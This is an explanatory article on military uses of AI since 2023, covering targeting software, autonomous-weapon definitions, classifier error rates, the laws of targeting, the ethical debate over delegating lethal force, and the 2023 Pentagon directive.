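# Military uses of AI in 2023 and the debate over human control of force

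## Autonomous weapons, decision support and the law of targeting

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is the use by armed forces of computer systems for tasks that normally require human perception, planning or reasoning. Much of it is routine, such as forecasting demand for spare parts, translating documents and running training simulators. The controversy concerns software that helps to find, choose and attack targets. Some of this software is built into weapons that can select a target and fire without anyone approving the shot, and some is used in headquarters to produce suggestions that people approve or reject. Since 2023 armed forces have used AI for targeting in several wars, while governments have argued over how much of a decision to use force may be left to a machine.

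### The targeting process

An attack comes near the end of a sequence of steps that soldiers call the targeting process. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists the phases as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A truck-mounted rocket launcher that its crew has hidden near a town can illustrate these phases.

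To *find* a launcher, analysts search satellite pictures, drone video and intercepted calls. Armed forces collect far more of this material than their staffs can look at, so software that marks vehicles in video or sifts messages is useful. To *fix* the launcher, analysts establish its exact location and confirm that it is a launcher, often with a second sensor. Software can help by matching a radar track to a photograph. To *track* it, they follow it as it moves, and a program can follow the same shape from frame to frame.

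Most of the decisions are made in the *target* phase. Staff officers consider whether attacking the launcher would be lawful and worthwhile, choose a weapon, estimate how many civilians the blast would reach, and ask a commander for approval. Software can rank the launcher against other possible targets, propose the weapon and calculate the estimate. In the *engage* phase, someone fires the weapon. Onboard software may then steer the missile over the last part of its flight (terminal guidance), and in some weapons it also picks the object to hit. Finally, the staff *assess* the damage, perhaps with a program that compares pictures from before and after, and decide whether to strike again.

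Grand-Clément counts 18 military tasks that come before target selection, from logistics to information management, and suggests that decision-makers may find AI less controversial there because it is less visible. That lower visibility is a reason to examine those tasks more closely. If a program mislabels a delivery truck as a launcher in the *find* phase, the commander who later approves the strike sees a launcher on the screen, with coordinates and a blast estimate.

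### Kinds of weapon

States have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The most quoted definitions come from the U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which also determines which weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials. These definitions depend on who selects the target.

An **autonomous weapon system** is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The definition does not mention AI or learning, and a machine that follows simple fixed rules can meet it. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radar emitters. According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, the Harpy was arguably an autonomous weapon under the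 Pentagon's definition.

An **operator-supervised** autonomous weapon is one that a person can stop in time to prevent unacceptable damage. Warships have carried such weapons for decades. In automatic mode, the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun on many American ships, can detect an incoming missile, determine from its speed and course whether it threatens the ship, and open fire. The crew can still stop it. A missile flying just above the waves may come over the horizon a minute or less before it hits, which leaves little time for a person to approve firing.

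A **semi-autonomous weapon system** engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, a soldier locks the sight onto a particular tank and fires, and the missile then guides itself to the target. Software may also find potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator chooses the targets. Academic writers tend to say that such a weapon has a human "in the loop", and that an operator-supervised one has a human "on the loop".

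These categories describe how people use a machine as much as what it can do. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve each attack. A change in operating procedure would put the same drone in a different category.

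The phrase "specific target group" is also hard to apply. The Pentagon counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not a model of tank. Just Security asks about a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, may the swarm hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation? An operator selected the group, but the swarm would have to recognise its members one by one in a place the operator has not seen, which looks very much like selecting targets.

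### Decision support, and approval in seconds

An **AI decision-support system** helps people make decisions and is not itself a weapon. *Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes these systems as computerised tools that display, combine or analyse data and sometimes make recommendations or predictions. Some combine many functions. MetaConstellation, a product of the American company Palantir discussed in *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), brings together satellite, radar, acoustic and social-media data, runs recognition models over them and answers questions typed in plain language. Others are narrower, such as programs that rank possible targets. The best-known example is Lavender, which journalists reported in 2024 had scored people in Gaza by their likely membership of armed groups. Israel's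 military disputes that account.

Decision-support systems formally differ from autonomous weapons in that a person makes the decision, but how much this matters depends on what the person does before approving an attack. A drone might search an area and attack whatever its software classifies as a launcher. Alternatively, the same drone and software might send each launcher they find to an officer, who has ten seconds to approve a missile strike on its coordinates. The second arrangement has a human in the loop, but in ten seconds the officer can check little more than whether the picture looks roughly like the label. The officer has no time to check where the label came from, what the program discarded or who lives nearby.

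The Pentagon's directive defines target selection as the identification of a target for engagement, but in the second arrangement it is hard to say that the officer identified anything. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it would seem not to cover a program that recommends targets, however closely people follow its recommendations.

In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries twice fired at friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified as attacking missiles. Investigators found, in a phrase that Stewart and Hinds quote, that "operators were trained to trust the system's software". The operators were there to exercise discretion, but they had been taught not to use it. Much of the later argument over "meaningful human control", the contested standard that people must understand, direct and answer for each use of force, concerns what those operators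 should have been able to do.

### How a classifier turns data into a target

The main software in these systems is usually a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. People once wrote the rules for such programs by hand. Wood and colleagues trace decision-support systems back to the 1970s, when developers relied on intricate decision trees, and describe the more recent shift to training on data. For an image classifier, developers collect many thousands of pictures, and people label each one "launcher" or "not a launcher". A training procedure then gradually adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. Nobody specifies what a launcher looks like, so the program relies on whatever shapes, textures and surroundings went with the label in the training pictures, and even its developers may find it hard to discover which.

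The trained program gives each new picture a score, say between 0 and 1. A high score means that the picture resembles those that people labelled "launcher". A score of 0.9 is right nine times in ten only if the developers have compared scores with outcomes and corrected for any difference.

To get from a score to a label, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the program reports a launcher. Suppose that drones film 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, and that the threshold is 0.5. The program flags 90 of the launchers and misses 10. The misses are *false negatives*. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 ordinary vehicles, and these are *false positives*. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that really are what the program reports:

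precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 90 / (90 + 198) ≈ 31%

So more than two-thirds of the flagged vehicles are harmless, even though the program has classified about 98% of all the vehicles correctly. Its maker could truthfully advertise the 98% figure, but a commander needs to know how many of the flagged vehicles are harmless.

At a higher threshold of 0.9, the program might flag only 60 launchers and 20 ordinary vehicles. Precision would rise to 75%, but the program would miss 40 launchers, which would go on firing. No setting removes both kinds of error, and the tolerable mix depends on what happens to a flagged vehicle. A low threshold makes sense if an analyst will spend an hour checking the vehicle, but not if a missile follows. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore deciding how many wrong targets to accept for each right one, though the choice may look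 like a technical detail.

A further difficulty with classifying people is that the labels are hard to check. Someone can in principle inspect a vehicle afterwards to see what it was, but the training labels for "member of an armed group" may be only the earlier opinions of intelligence officers. A program that matches those opinions 95% of the time has reproduced the officers' judgement, including their mistakes, and nobody has yet measured how often the officers were right.

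### When conditions change

A test score measures a program's performance on data like its training data, but conditions in war can differ from those in that data. Snow can cover the ground, a new drone can carry a different camera, and crews can cover their vehicles with nets or branches. The features the program learned to associate with "launcher" may then no longer indicate one. The program still returns a confidence score, which may be high even if the identification is wrong.

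Precision can fall sharply even if the classifier works exactly as well as before. If the imaginary program, with its threshold at 0.5, were used in a district where 10 vehicles in 10,000 are launchers instead of 100, it would flag 9 of them and about 200 ordinary vehicles. Precision would drop from 31% to about 4% because launchers are rarer there.

Behaviour also changes, which can make older data less useful. An American drone strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021, killed ten civilians. The responsible commander said afterwards that there had been no time to establish a "pattern of life", the ordinary comings and goings around a place. Stewart and Hinds argue that old video of the city would not have helped much, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people moved. A program trained on such video would not have learned these new patterns.

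Adversaries also try to cause errors. The Pentagon lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure, and requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. Such tests help, but they cannot include tricks that nobody has thought of yet. Using several programs in sequence increases the risk of error because, as Stewart and Hinds point out, a small inadequacy in one output skews the next. If three programs each get nine cases in ten right, and their errors are independent, all three are right in only about 73% of cases. The person reviewing the final recommendation may be unable to tell which program went wrong.

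### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict, and most of its rules on targeting appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but they accept that its core principles bind them as customary law.

*Distinction* means that attackers may direct force only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and attackers may not target fighters who are surrendering or incapacitated by wounds. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time, so the status of a bridge, for example, can change within days. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian,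 the attacker must presume that they are.

*Proportionality* applies once the target is lawful. Commanders must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Compliance with the rule depends on what they could reasonably expect before the attack, not on how many civilians it killed.

*Precautions* are the practical duties of care. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. Of the rules of targeting, these are the hardest to follow at speed. Advocates of decision support reply that software speeds up the slow steps and leaves more time for care at the end. Stewart and Hinds think this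 oversimplifies, because understanding builds throughout the process, and a planner who has not worked through a plan knows less about the situation it is meant for. They seem right, although commanders could still choose to have their staff spend an hour saved on sorting video watching the target.

Some questions in these rules can be answered by measurement, such as whether an object is a launcher, how far a blast will reach, and roughly how many people sleep in a building. Software can estimate the answers with a margin of error, and may do so better than a tired officer. Other questions are harder to quantify. The value of disabling a launcher depends on what it would have fired at tomorrow, how many others the enemy has, and what the commander is trying to achieve that week. To judge whether civilian harm is "excessive", somebody must then weigh that value against lives, and the two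 have no common unit. Armed forces do sometimes use numbers here. American commanders in Iraq used cut-off values for expected civilian deaths, above which a strike needed approval from higher up, but these values only determined who would judge whether the harm was excessive. HCSS (2025), a security research institute in The Hague, warns that decision-support tools may reduce proportionality to numerical computation. Intention is also hard to measure. A man carrying a rifle may be a fighter, a guard or a farmer, and a fighter with raised hands may be surrendering or signalling to a friend. Doubt is hard to measure too, because a classifier needs a numerical threshold and the treaty gives no percentage at which doubt begins.

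The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) concludes that AI outputs may inform decisions on whether a person or object is a lawful target but must not replace human judgement. This follows naturally from the targeting rules, which are addressed to people, but it does not settle how much weight an officer should give a system's score of 0.9.

### Reviewing a weapon before its use

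Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the article, but the Pentagon requires its own legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including modified ones.

Lawyers developed weapons review for munitions such as bullets and shells, which behave much the same wherever soldiers fire them. But the error rates of a weapon with a trained classifier depend on the place, the season, the threshold and the latest round of training. The Pentagon reasonably wants to be able to reprogram such systems quickly, because errors will turn up in use. Reviewers can approve the weapon for stated conditions, but then somebody has to notice when those conditions no longer hold, and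 substantial retraining may call for a new review.

Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software is a "means or method of warfare". A government that classes its target-ranking program as an intelligence tool may conclude that it does not need to conduct an Article 36 review, even if officers approve nearly everything the program recommends.

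## The case for and against delegation as it stood before 2023

Engineers, philosophers and lawyers were debating whether a machine may choose whom to kill long before any army had one that could do so competently. Four academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and Human Rights Watch called for a ban on "killer robots" in 2012. The *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, by the United Nations investigator Christof Heyns, asked states in April 2013 to suspend parts of the work on such weapons, and diplomats began discussing the subject in Geneva the following year. Almost everyone in this debate had in mind a robot that finds and attacks targets by itself. Much of the software that armies have used since 2023 only gives advice, so the arguments need re-examining before anyone applies them to it.

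### Machines without fear or anger

The humanitarian case for autonomous weapons came mainly from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech with US Army funding. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he started with how soldiers behave, citing a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported needlessly damaging Iraqi property or hitting or kicking a non-combatant. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and just 55% and 40% respectively said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent one. Mistreatment was nearly twice as common among troops with high levels of anger.

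A robot feels no anger and, more usefully, has no need to protect itself. A soldier who sees an unclear figure approaching with something in one hand may die by waiting, but a robot can wait, move closer and fire only if the figure fires first, at the risk of losing a machine. Arkin adds that robots could carry better sensors than human eyes, combine information faster, and report abuses by the soldiers around them. They could also avoid fitting new information to existing beliefs, a human habit that may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

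In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin suggested that armies might even have a moral duty to use robots if robots obeyed the law better than soldiers did. But the prototype had run only in simulation, and Arkin expected robots to reach that standard "not soon and not easily", and first in narrow situations in wars between states. Arkin also supported Heyns's call for a moratorium.

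In reply, another roboticist, Noel Sharkey (2012), pointed out in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that Arkin's "ethical governor", a program meant to block unlawful attacks, depended on information from systems that nobody had yet built. A program cannot follow a rule against shooting civilians if it cannot identify them. The Harpy drone can check whether a radar is friendly, but not whether it stands on an anti-aircraft post or on the roof of a school. Programmers also cannot simply write in a definition of a civilian, because Additional Protocol I defines one only as someone who is not a combatant.

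Sharkey divides proportionality into a hard problem, deciding whether to attack at all, and an easy one, choosing the munition that does the least harm. In an attack near a school with 200 pupils, the choice of munition might mean that 50 of them are killed instead of all 200. Software already helped with that choice.

Some of this is out of date. Sharkey expected even limited visual discrimination, in tightly constrained settings, to take up to fifty years, but software that marks vehicles in drone video is now ordinary. The hard problem has not seen the same progress. Arkin's evidence also supports less than it seems to, because kicking a prisoner or smashing up a house is not a targeting error. A robot that never did such things could still choose worse targets than a soldier who did. Arkin counts soldiers' reluctance to shoot as another failing, citing interviews with 400 American soldiers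 in the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at enemy positions (historians have since doubted the figure). Heyns counts the same reluctance among the restraints that keep people from using force. A machine would not have this reluctance, and would not refuse an order to commit a massacre. *Crimes of dispassion*, an article on the ethics of autonomous weapons, adds that killing without passion can wear down moral restraint in the people who order it.

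### Speed, reach and fewer soldiers at risk

Armed forces were interested for more practical reasons. Machines react faster than people, stay on station longer and let a small force do more. An autonomous drone can also keep operating after the enemy jams its radio link. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, opposed such weapons but expected these pressures to prevail. Especially in air combat, a decision may be needed faster than a person can make it. Once one country has weapons that can attack without human approval, its rivals have a strong incentive to follow.

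Advocates also said robots would save soldiers' lives, but a remotely piloted drone keeps people out of the aircraft just as well. The case for letting the drone select its own targets therefore has to rest on speed, lost communications links and the number of machines one person can direct.

Heyns replied that a state which risks none of its own people may fight more often. Where the public would not support sending troops, a state without robots might not fight at all. More frequent wars could kill more people in total, even if each war killed fewer. Heyns also expected the danger to shift onto the other side's fighters and civilians. An enemy with no soldiers to shoot at might also attack the civilians of the state that sent the robots.

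The objection that autonomous weapons make war less dangerous for the side that has them would also apply to smart bombs, or anything else with that effect. Heyns answers that reducing the risk to soldiers differs in kind from removing it, since a war without risk to one side is closer to one-sided killing. This distinction is hard to use against autonomy in particular, because crews who fly drones from another continent already face almost no risk. The worry that wars will become more frequent seems sounder, though it applies to remote warfare generally.

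### The responsibility gap

Sparrow asks the reader to imagine an aircraft under the control of a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There was no malfunction. The machine had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a person had done it, prosecutors would charge that person with a war crime. The argument that nobody can fairly take the machine's place in the dock runs roughly as follows:

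1. An army may use a weapon only if, as a rule, there is someone whom others can justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. A truly autonomous weapon learns from experience and acts on reasons of its own, so its makers and users do not determine what it attacks.
3. *The programmer* is not responsible. If the makers warned that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyers took on that risk. If it learned the behaviour later, blaming the programmer is like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
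4. *The commander* is not responsible either. Officers answer for artillery shells that land off target, but here the machine chose the target, and the more it really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer.
5. *The machine* cannot be responsible, because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires something that can suffer. A machine that could suffer would be a moral person, and sending it to die in place of soldiers would gain nothing.
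6. Therefore nobody can justly answer for the deaths, and using the weapon is wrong.

The first premise allows for accidents, since Sparrow objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible. He argues that killing people without anyone answering for it disrespects them by treating them like vermin. The fourth step is the weakest, as Sparrow partly concedes. An army can declare the commander responsible, but it may then punish the commander for a choice he or she did not control. Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who has enough independence to escape an adult's control but too little to deserve blame.

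Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use that comparison to argue the opposite. Nobody doubts that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adults who helped him are responsible for killings by the children the group abducted and armed in central Africa. Giving a lethal task to someone not quite competent to perform it is negligence, and people are responsible for the results of their negligence. Officers and politicians would likewise be responsible if they sent out a robot that was nearly but not fully a moral agent.

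Simpson and Müller then treat robots as engineers treat bridges. Every bridge has a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability it ought to have given the costs and who bears them. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If an overweight lorry brings it down, the driver is. If a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys it, perhaps nobody is, because the money needed to build for such a flood could do more good elsewhere. For robots, regulators would set the tolerance level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would stay within the stated conditions of use. Some civilians would still die with nobody to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this, which they call a blameworthiness gap, and point out that society already lives with one for medicines that harm a few patients in every thousand.

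But the patients also stand to benefit. Why should civilians accept a risk from an enemy's robots? The answer depends on how a policy spreads risk, which they illustrate with a population of 20 million (the first three rows come from the philosopher James Lenman):

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
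| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it seems wrong because it makes a million people five times less safe for the sake of the rest. G benefits people unequally but leaves nobody worse off. Using robots resembles G whenever civilians' risk of unjust death from a force with robots (*r*₂) is lower than their risk from an all-human force (*r*₁), because the soldiers escape the danger altogether and the civilians face less of it. Simpson and Müller would permit the robots if *r*₂ is both lower than *r*₁ and as low as the technology allows.

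This seems the better account of the weapons that exist. A trained classifier has no ends of its own, and an officer who knows its error rate is much more like Sparrow's artillery officer than like the parent of a grown child. But the condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose robots wrongly kill a civilian in 1 strike in 100 where soldiers do so in 2, and commanders order three times as many strikes because the robots are cheap and put none of their own soldiers at risk. Civilians then face one and a half times as much danger as before, even though the weapon is more accurate. A manufacturer's test results cannot show whether *r*₂ is below *r*₁, because that also depends on how often people use the weapon.

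Delegation also complicates criminal liability. Commanders are liable for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to act, but Heyns doubts that many would understand a robot's programming well enough for that test to apply. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone of high standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would instead divide responsibility along the chain of command. Either scheme could work as law. The first guarantees that there is somebody to punish, but that person may have done nothing wrong, which was Sparrow's original objection.

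### Dignity, artillery and mines

Heyns thought it might be inherently wrong to let autonomous weapons decide whom to kill, enemy soldiers included, even if the weapons obeyed the law and saved lives on average. If it is, no level of technical competence can justify them. Heyns wanted a human being to deliberate over lethal force and bear the moral burden of each life lost. People let machines judge whether a ball was out, but not whether a defendant is guilty. Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that people have a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force unless people determine in every case that the force is legitimate. Human Rights Watch objects that algorithms reduce the people they target to data points.

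Artillery is an awkward case for this view. A gunner who shells a wood kills people whom nobody has looked at, let alone considered individually. If dignity requires a decision about every victim, it rules out much of modern warfare. Asaro's wording can avoid that result, because an officer judges each bombardment, choosing a particular wood at a particular time for a reason. But an officer who releases a drone to attack tanks in the same wood for the next ten minutes has also made such a judgement. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) objects that the users of an autonomous weapon do not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or where or when. That is true of the drone over the wood, but much more so of one that searches a province for a month. The principle seems to permit the first drone and forbid the second, with no clear line between them.

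The dignity argument condemns anti-personnel mines because a mine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps years later, without anyone deciding on that death. The argument's supporters are content with this conclusion. Heyns lists the point among the reasons for the treaty ban on mines, and Sparrow says something very similar about responsibility.

A harder objection to the dignity argument is that it is unclear what the victim gains from a human decision. A soldier torn apart by a shell has not obviously died with more dignity than one selected by a program. If machines would kill five civilians where soldiers would kill ten, insisting on a human decision means five more deaths, and those five people might not have thought the principle worth dying for. Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, names Birnbacher and Pop among the critics of relying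 on dignity. The argument may work better as a claim about what people who kill must be willing to do than about how their victims die. It would then be a moral conviction that many share and that no weapons test could confirm or refute.

### Fast systems that meet each other

Other critics worried about what happens when two armies have these weapons. According to the summary in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer warned in 2017 of arms races and escalation, and Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, warned in 2016 of failures that cascade at machine speed. In a hypothetical case, two navies patrol a disputed strait with armed drones. One drone swerves to avoid a bird, a drone on the other side classifies the swerve as the start of an attack and fires, and the first navy's drones return fire. The drones might exchange fire a dozen times before any officer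 understands the first exchange. The two governments are then in a battle neither wanted, even though every drone has worked as its designers intended.

Tests might not reveal the danger beforehand, because each navy keeps its software secret and nobody can test the two fleets together. A flaw in a program is also present in every copy, unlike a tired gunner's mistake. And if the side that fires first usually wins, both sides have a reason to let their drones fire on weaker evidence.

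Asaro draws a comparison with the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points, or 9%, in the Dow Jones share index. The market recovered most of the loss within the hour, and regulators later extended the rules that pause trading when prices move sharply. No one can halt two hostile fleets at once the way an exchange can halt all its traders.

The best reply to the stability argument is that frightened people have started fights too, and a state that loses an expendable drone can wait before responding. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The example only partly supports this reply, because the restraint came from a person who had hours to think. A government could preserve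 that pause by requiring human approval for the first shot, but would lose some of the speed that made the weapon attractive. Before 2023 the stability argument rested on analogy and reasoning like this, and there was no recorded case of autonomous weapons starting a war.

### What better machines would settle

If trials showed that a weapon mistook civilians for fighters half as often as trained infantry do, the objection based on distinction would no longer apply under the conditions tested. The objection based on proportionality would remain, because there are no agreed right answers for scoring a machine's judgments. Simpson and Müller's condition would be met if the overall risk to civilians also fell. Sparrow could reply that nobody could be held responsible for the wrongful deaths that still occurred, even if there were fewer of them. But if the weapon behaved predictably, the claim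 that its commander had no control would be weaker.

Reliability does not remove the other objections, and it strengthens one of them. Two well-made systems can still interact badly, as in the strait. A weapon that works well gives leaders less reason to avoid a war, so better performance adds to the worry that wars will become more frequent. The dignity objection is unaffected because people who hold it consider error rates irrelevant, which may explain why they and Arkin so often seem to be discussing different things.

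### From weapons to advice

Arkin's case also applies fairly well to decision support. Software can supply sensor data and is unaffected by danger, while a person makes the judgements that Sharkey says software cannot make. Asaro, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, also wants research money to go into helping human decision-makers behave more ethically. The legal objections apply to decision support only to the extent that people approve recommendations without checking them. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting information, offer some evidence of how often this happens.

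In 2007, Sparrow described the problem of assigning responsibility using the example of a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to interpret radar data and mark icons as friend or foe. If the pilot fires because an icon is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is to blame. With an autonomous weapon, no one seems to be responsible. When a person must approve a computer's recommendation, there is always a name on the approval, and that person may be blamed for an error that only the developers, or the staff who set the threshold, could have prevented.

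Asaro's duty is formally met whenever a person approves the strike, but meeting it in substance depends on whether that person actually deliberates. The objection that people are reduced to data points applies as much to systems that score people as to systems that fire on them. The stability argument weakens most, since requiring a person to approve each shot slows the exchange down. It still has some force because advice can push a military staff toward escalation, which researchers have since studied in wargames.

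### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Libya seemed to report that autonomous weapons had already been used in combat. The panel wrote that in 2020, when the Tripoli government's forces drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar, drones had hunted down retreating soldiers and supply convoys. Among these drones it listed "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish rotor drone that carries an explosive charge into its target. According to the panel, operators had programmed these weapons to attack without a data link. Newspapers soon announced the first killing by an autonomous robot.

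The panel did not establish that any Kargu-2 selected its own target in these attacks, and it did not identify anyone killed by one. A drone that needs no data link might search for targets on its own, or it might fly at a target that an operator marked before the link broke. In the second case, it would be a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, said later in 2021 that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed the button, though the company had an obvious interest in saying so.

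The wreckage could not show which account was right, because the two differ over a software setting and what the operator did. Heyns had suggested in 2013 that states fit autonomous weapons with recording devices and review the footage after every lethal use. Without such records, investigators may be unable to tell whether a responsibility gap exists in a given case, or whose responsibility is in question.

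### What the public accepts

Public opinion has some standing in this argument because the Martens clause, an old provision of the law of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". Opponents of autonomous weapons have often cited the clause. The broadest recent evidence on public opinion comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). For this paper, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries (the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland).

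Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate how appropriate they found six uses of AI. Three were non-lethal: analysing satellite images for supply routes, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

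In all nine countries, people preferred the non-lethal uses and rated the fully autonomous system lowest, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The researchers give the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4, which is consistent with their treating the British average as below the midpoint.) They also note that the item describes a defensive system, and that people would probably have objected more to an offensive one.

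Across all six uses, the strongest predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 of a point more support. A hawkish attitude to military force came next, at 0.17. Agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, and that autonomous weapons are immoral, was almost unrelated to support (−0.01). For the autonomous lethal system alone, it predicted lower support, with a standardised effect of −0.17, compared with 0.74 for belief in AI's benefits. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive overall, possibly because they did not want rivals to have it first.

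The moral objection that campaigners made before 2023 has real public support, but mostly against weapons that act alone. Respondents objected less to software that picks out targets for an air strike. The survey did not ask whether people would accept an autonomous weapon that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, and it did not include Ukraine or Israel.

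## The American directive and the voluntary declarations of early 2023

By the beginning of 2023, the debate over autonomous weapons had produced no treaty. The United States had its own written rules in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and which binds only the Department of Defense. The Pentagon has to update or cancel its directives within ten years, and a new version of 3000.09 took effect on January 25, 2023. Three weeks later, at a conference in The Hague, dozens of governments endorsed a statement on the responsible use of military AI, and the United States announced a declaration of its own.

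### What the directive requires

The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The U.S. Department of Defense does not define "appropriate", and the rule does not require a person to approve each shot. A ship's captain who expects a missile attack might exercise judgment by switching the defensive guns to automatic. A commander using a drone that hunts rocket launchers might exercise it by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target, perhaps half an hour before the drone finds anything.

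A weapon must also complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The 2012 version limited only the time. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted that version, takes the addition to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023). But the directive sets no numerical limits. A drone could comply whether it searched one wood for ten minutes or a province for a month, if that was what the commander wanted, and senior officials would have to decide whether a month was too long.

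Testers must test weapons against opponents who adapt and look for behaviour that nobody planned. Once a weapon is in service, the organisation that owns it must watch for changes in its software or surroundings that call for more testing. This is sensible, because a classifier's error rate changes with the season and the enemy. The display must show operators which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform itself. The technology and data must also be auditable and explainable, which may be difficult for a trained classifier.

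The Pentagon says it aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding risk by never attacking.

### Who has to approve a weapon

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second-highest military officer. Before the weapon enters service, it needs a second approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Vice Chairman, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment.

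At the first review, the officials examine the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Among other things, they have to verify that the weapon selects targets in a way that accounts for the risk to everything that is not a target. At the second review, they examine the test results, the operators' training and a completed legal review. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly.

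Laboratories can build and test prototypes before the reviews, because formal development begins only after the early technical work. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need".

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews, although they still need testing and a legal review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that arrive very fast or in large numbers. They may select only equipment as targets.
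3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed vehicles or vessels with nobody aboard, again only against equipment.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a jammer that disables a drone's electronics.

The directive refers to equipment as "materiel", a term that Scharre explains covers objects such as aircraft, vehicles and missiles, but not people. However, a truck usually has a driver, and the exemptions do not distinguish between occupied and unoccupied equipment.

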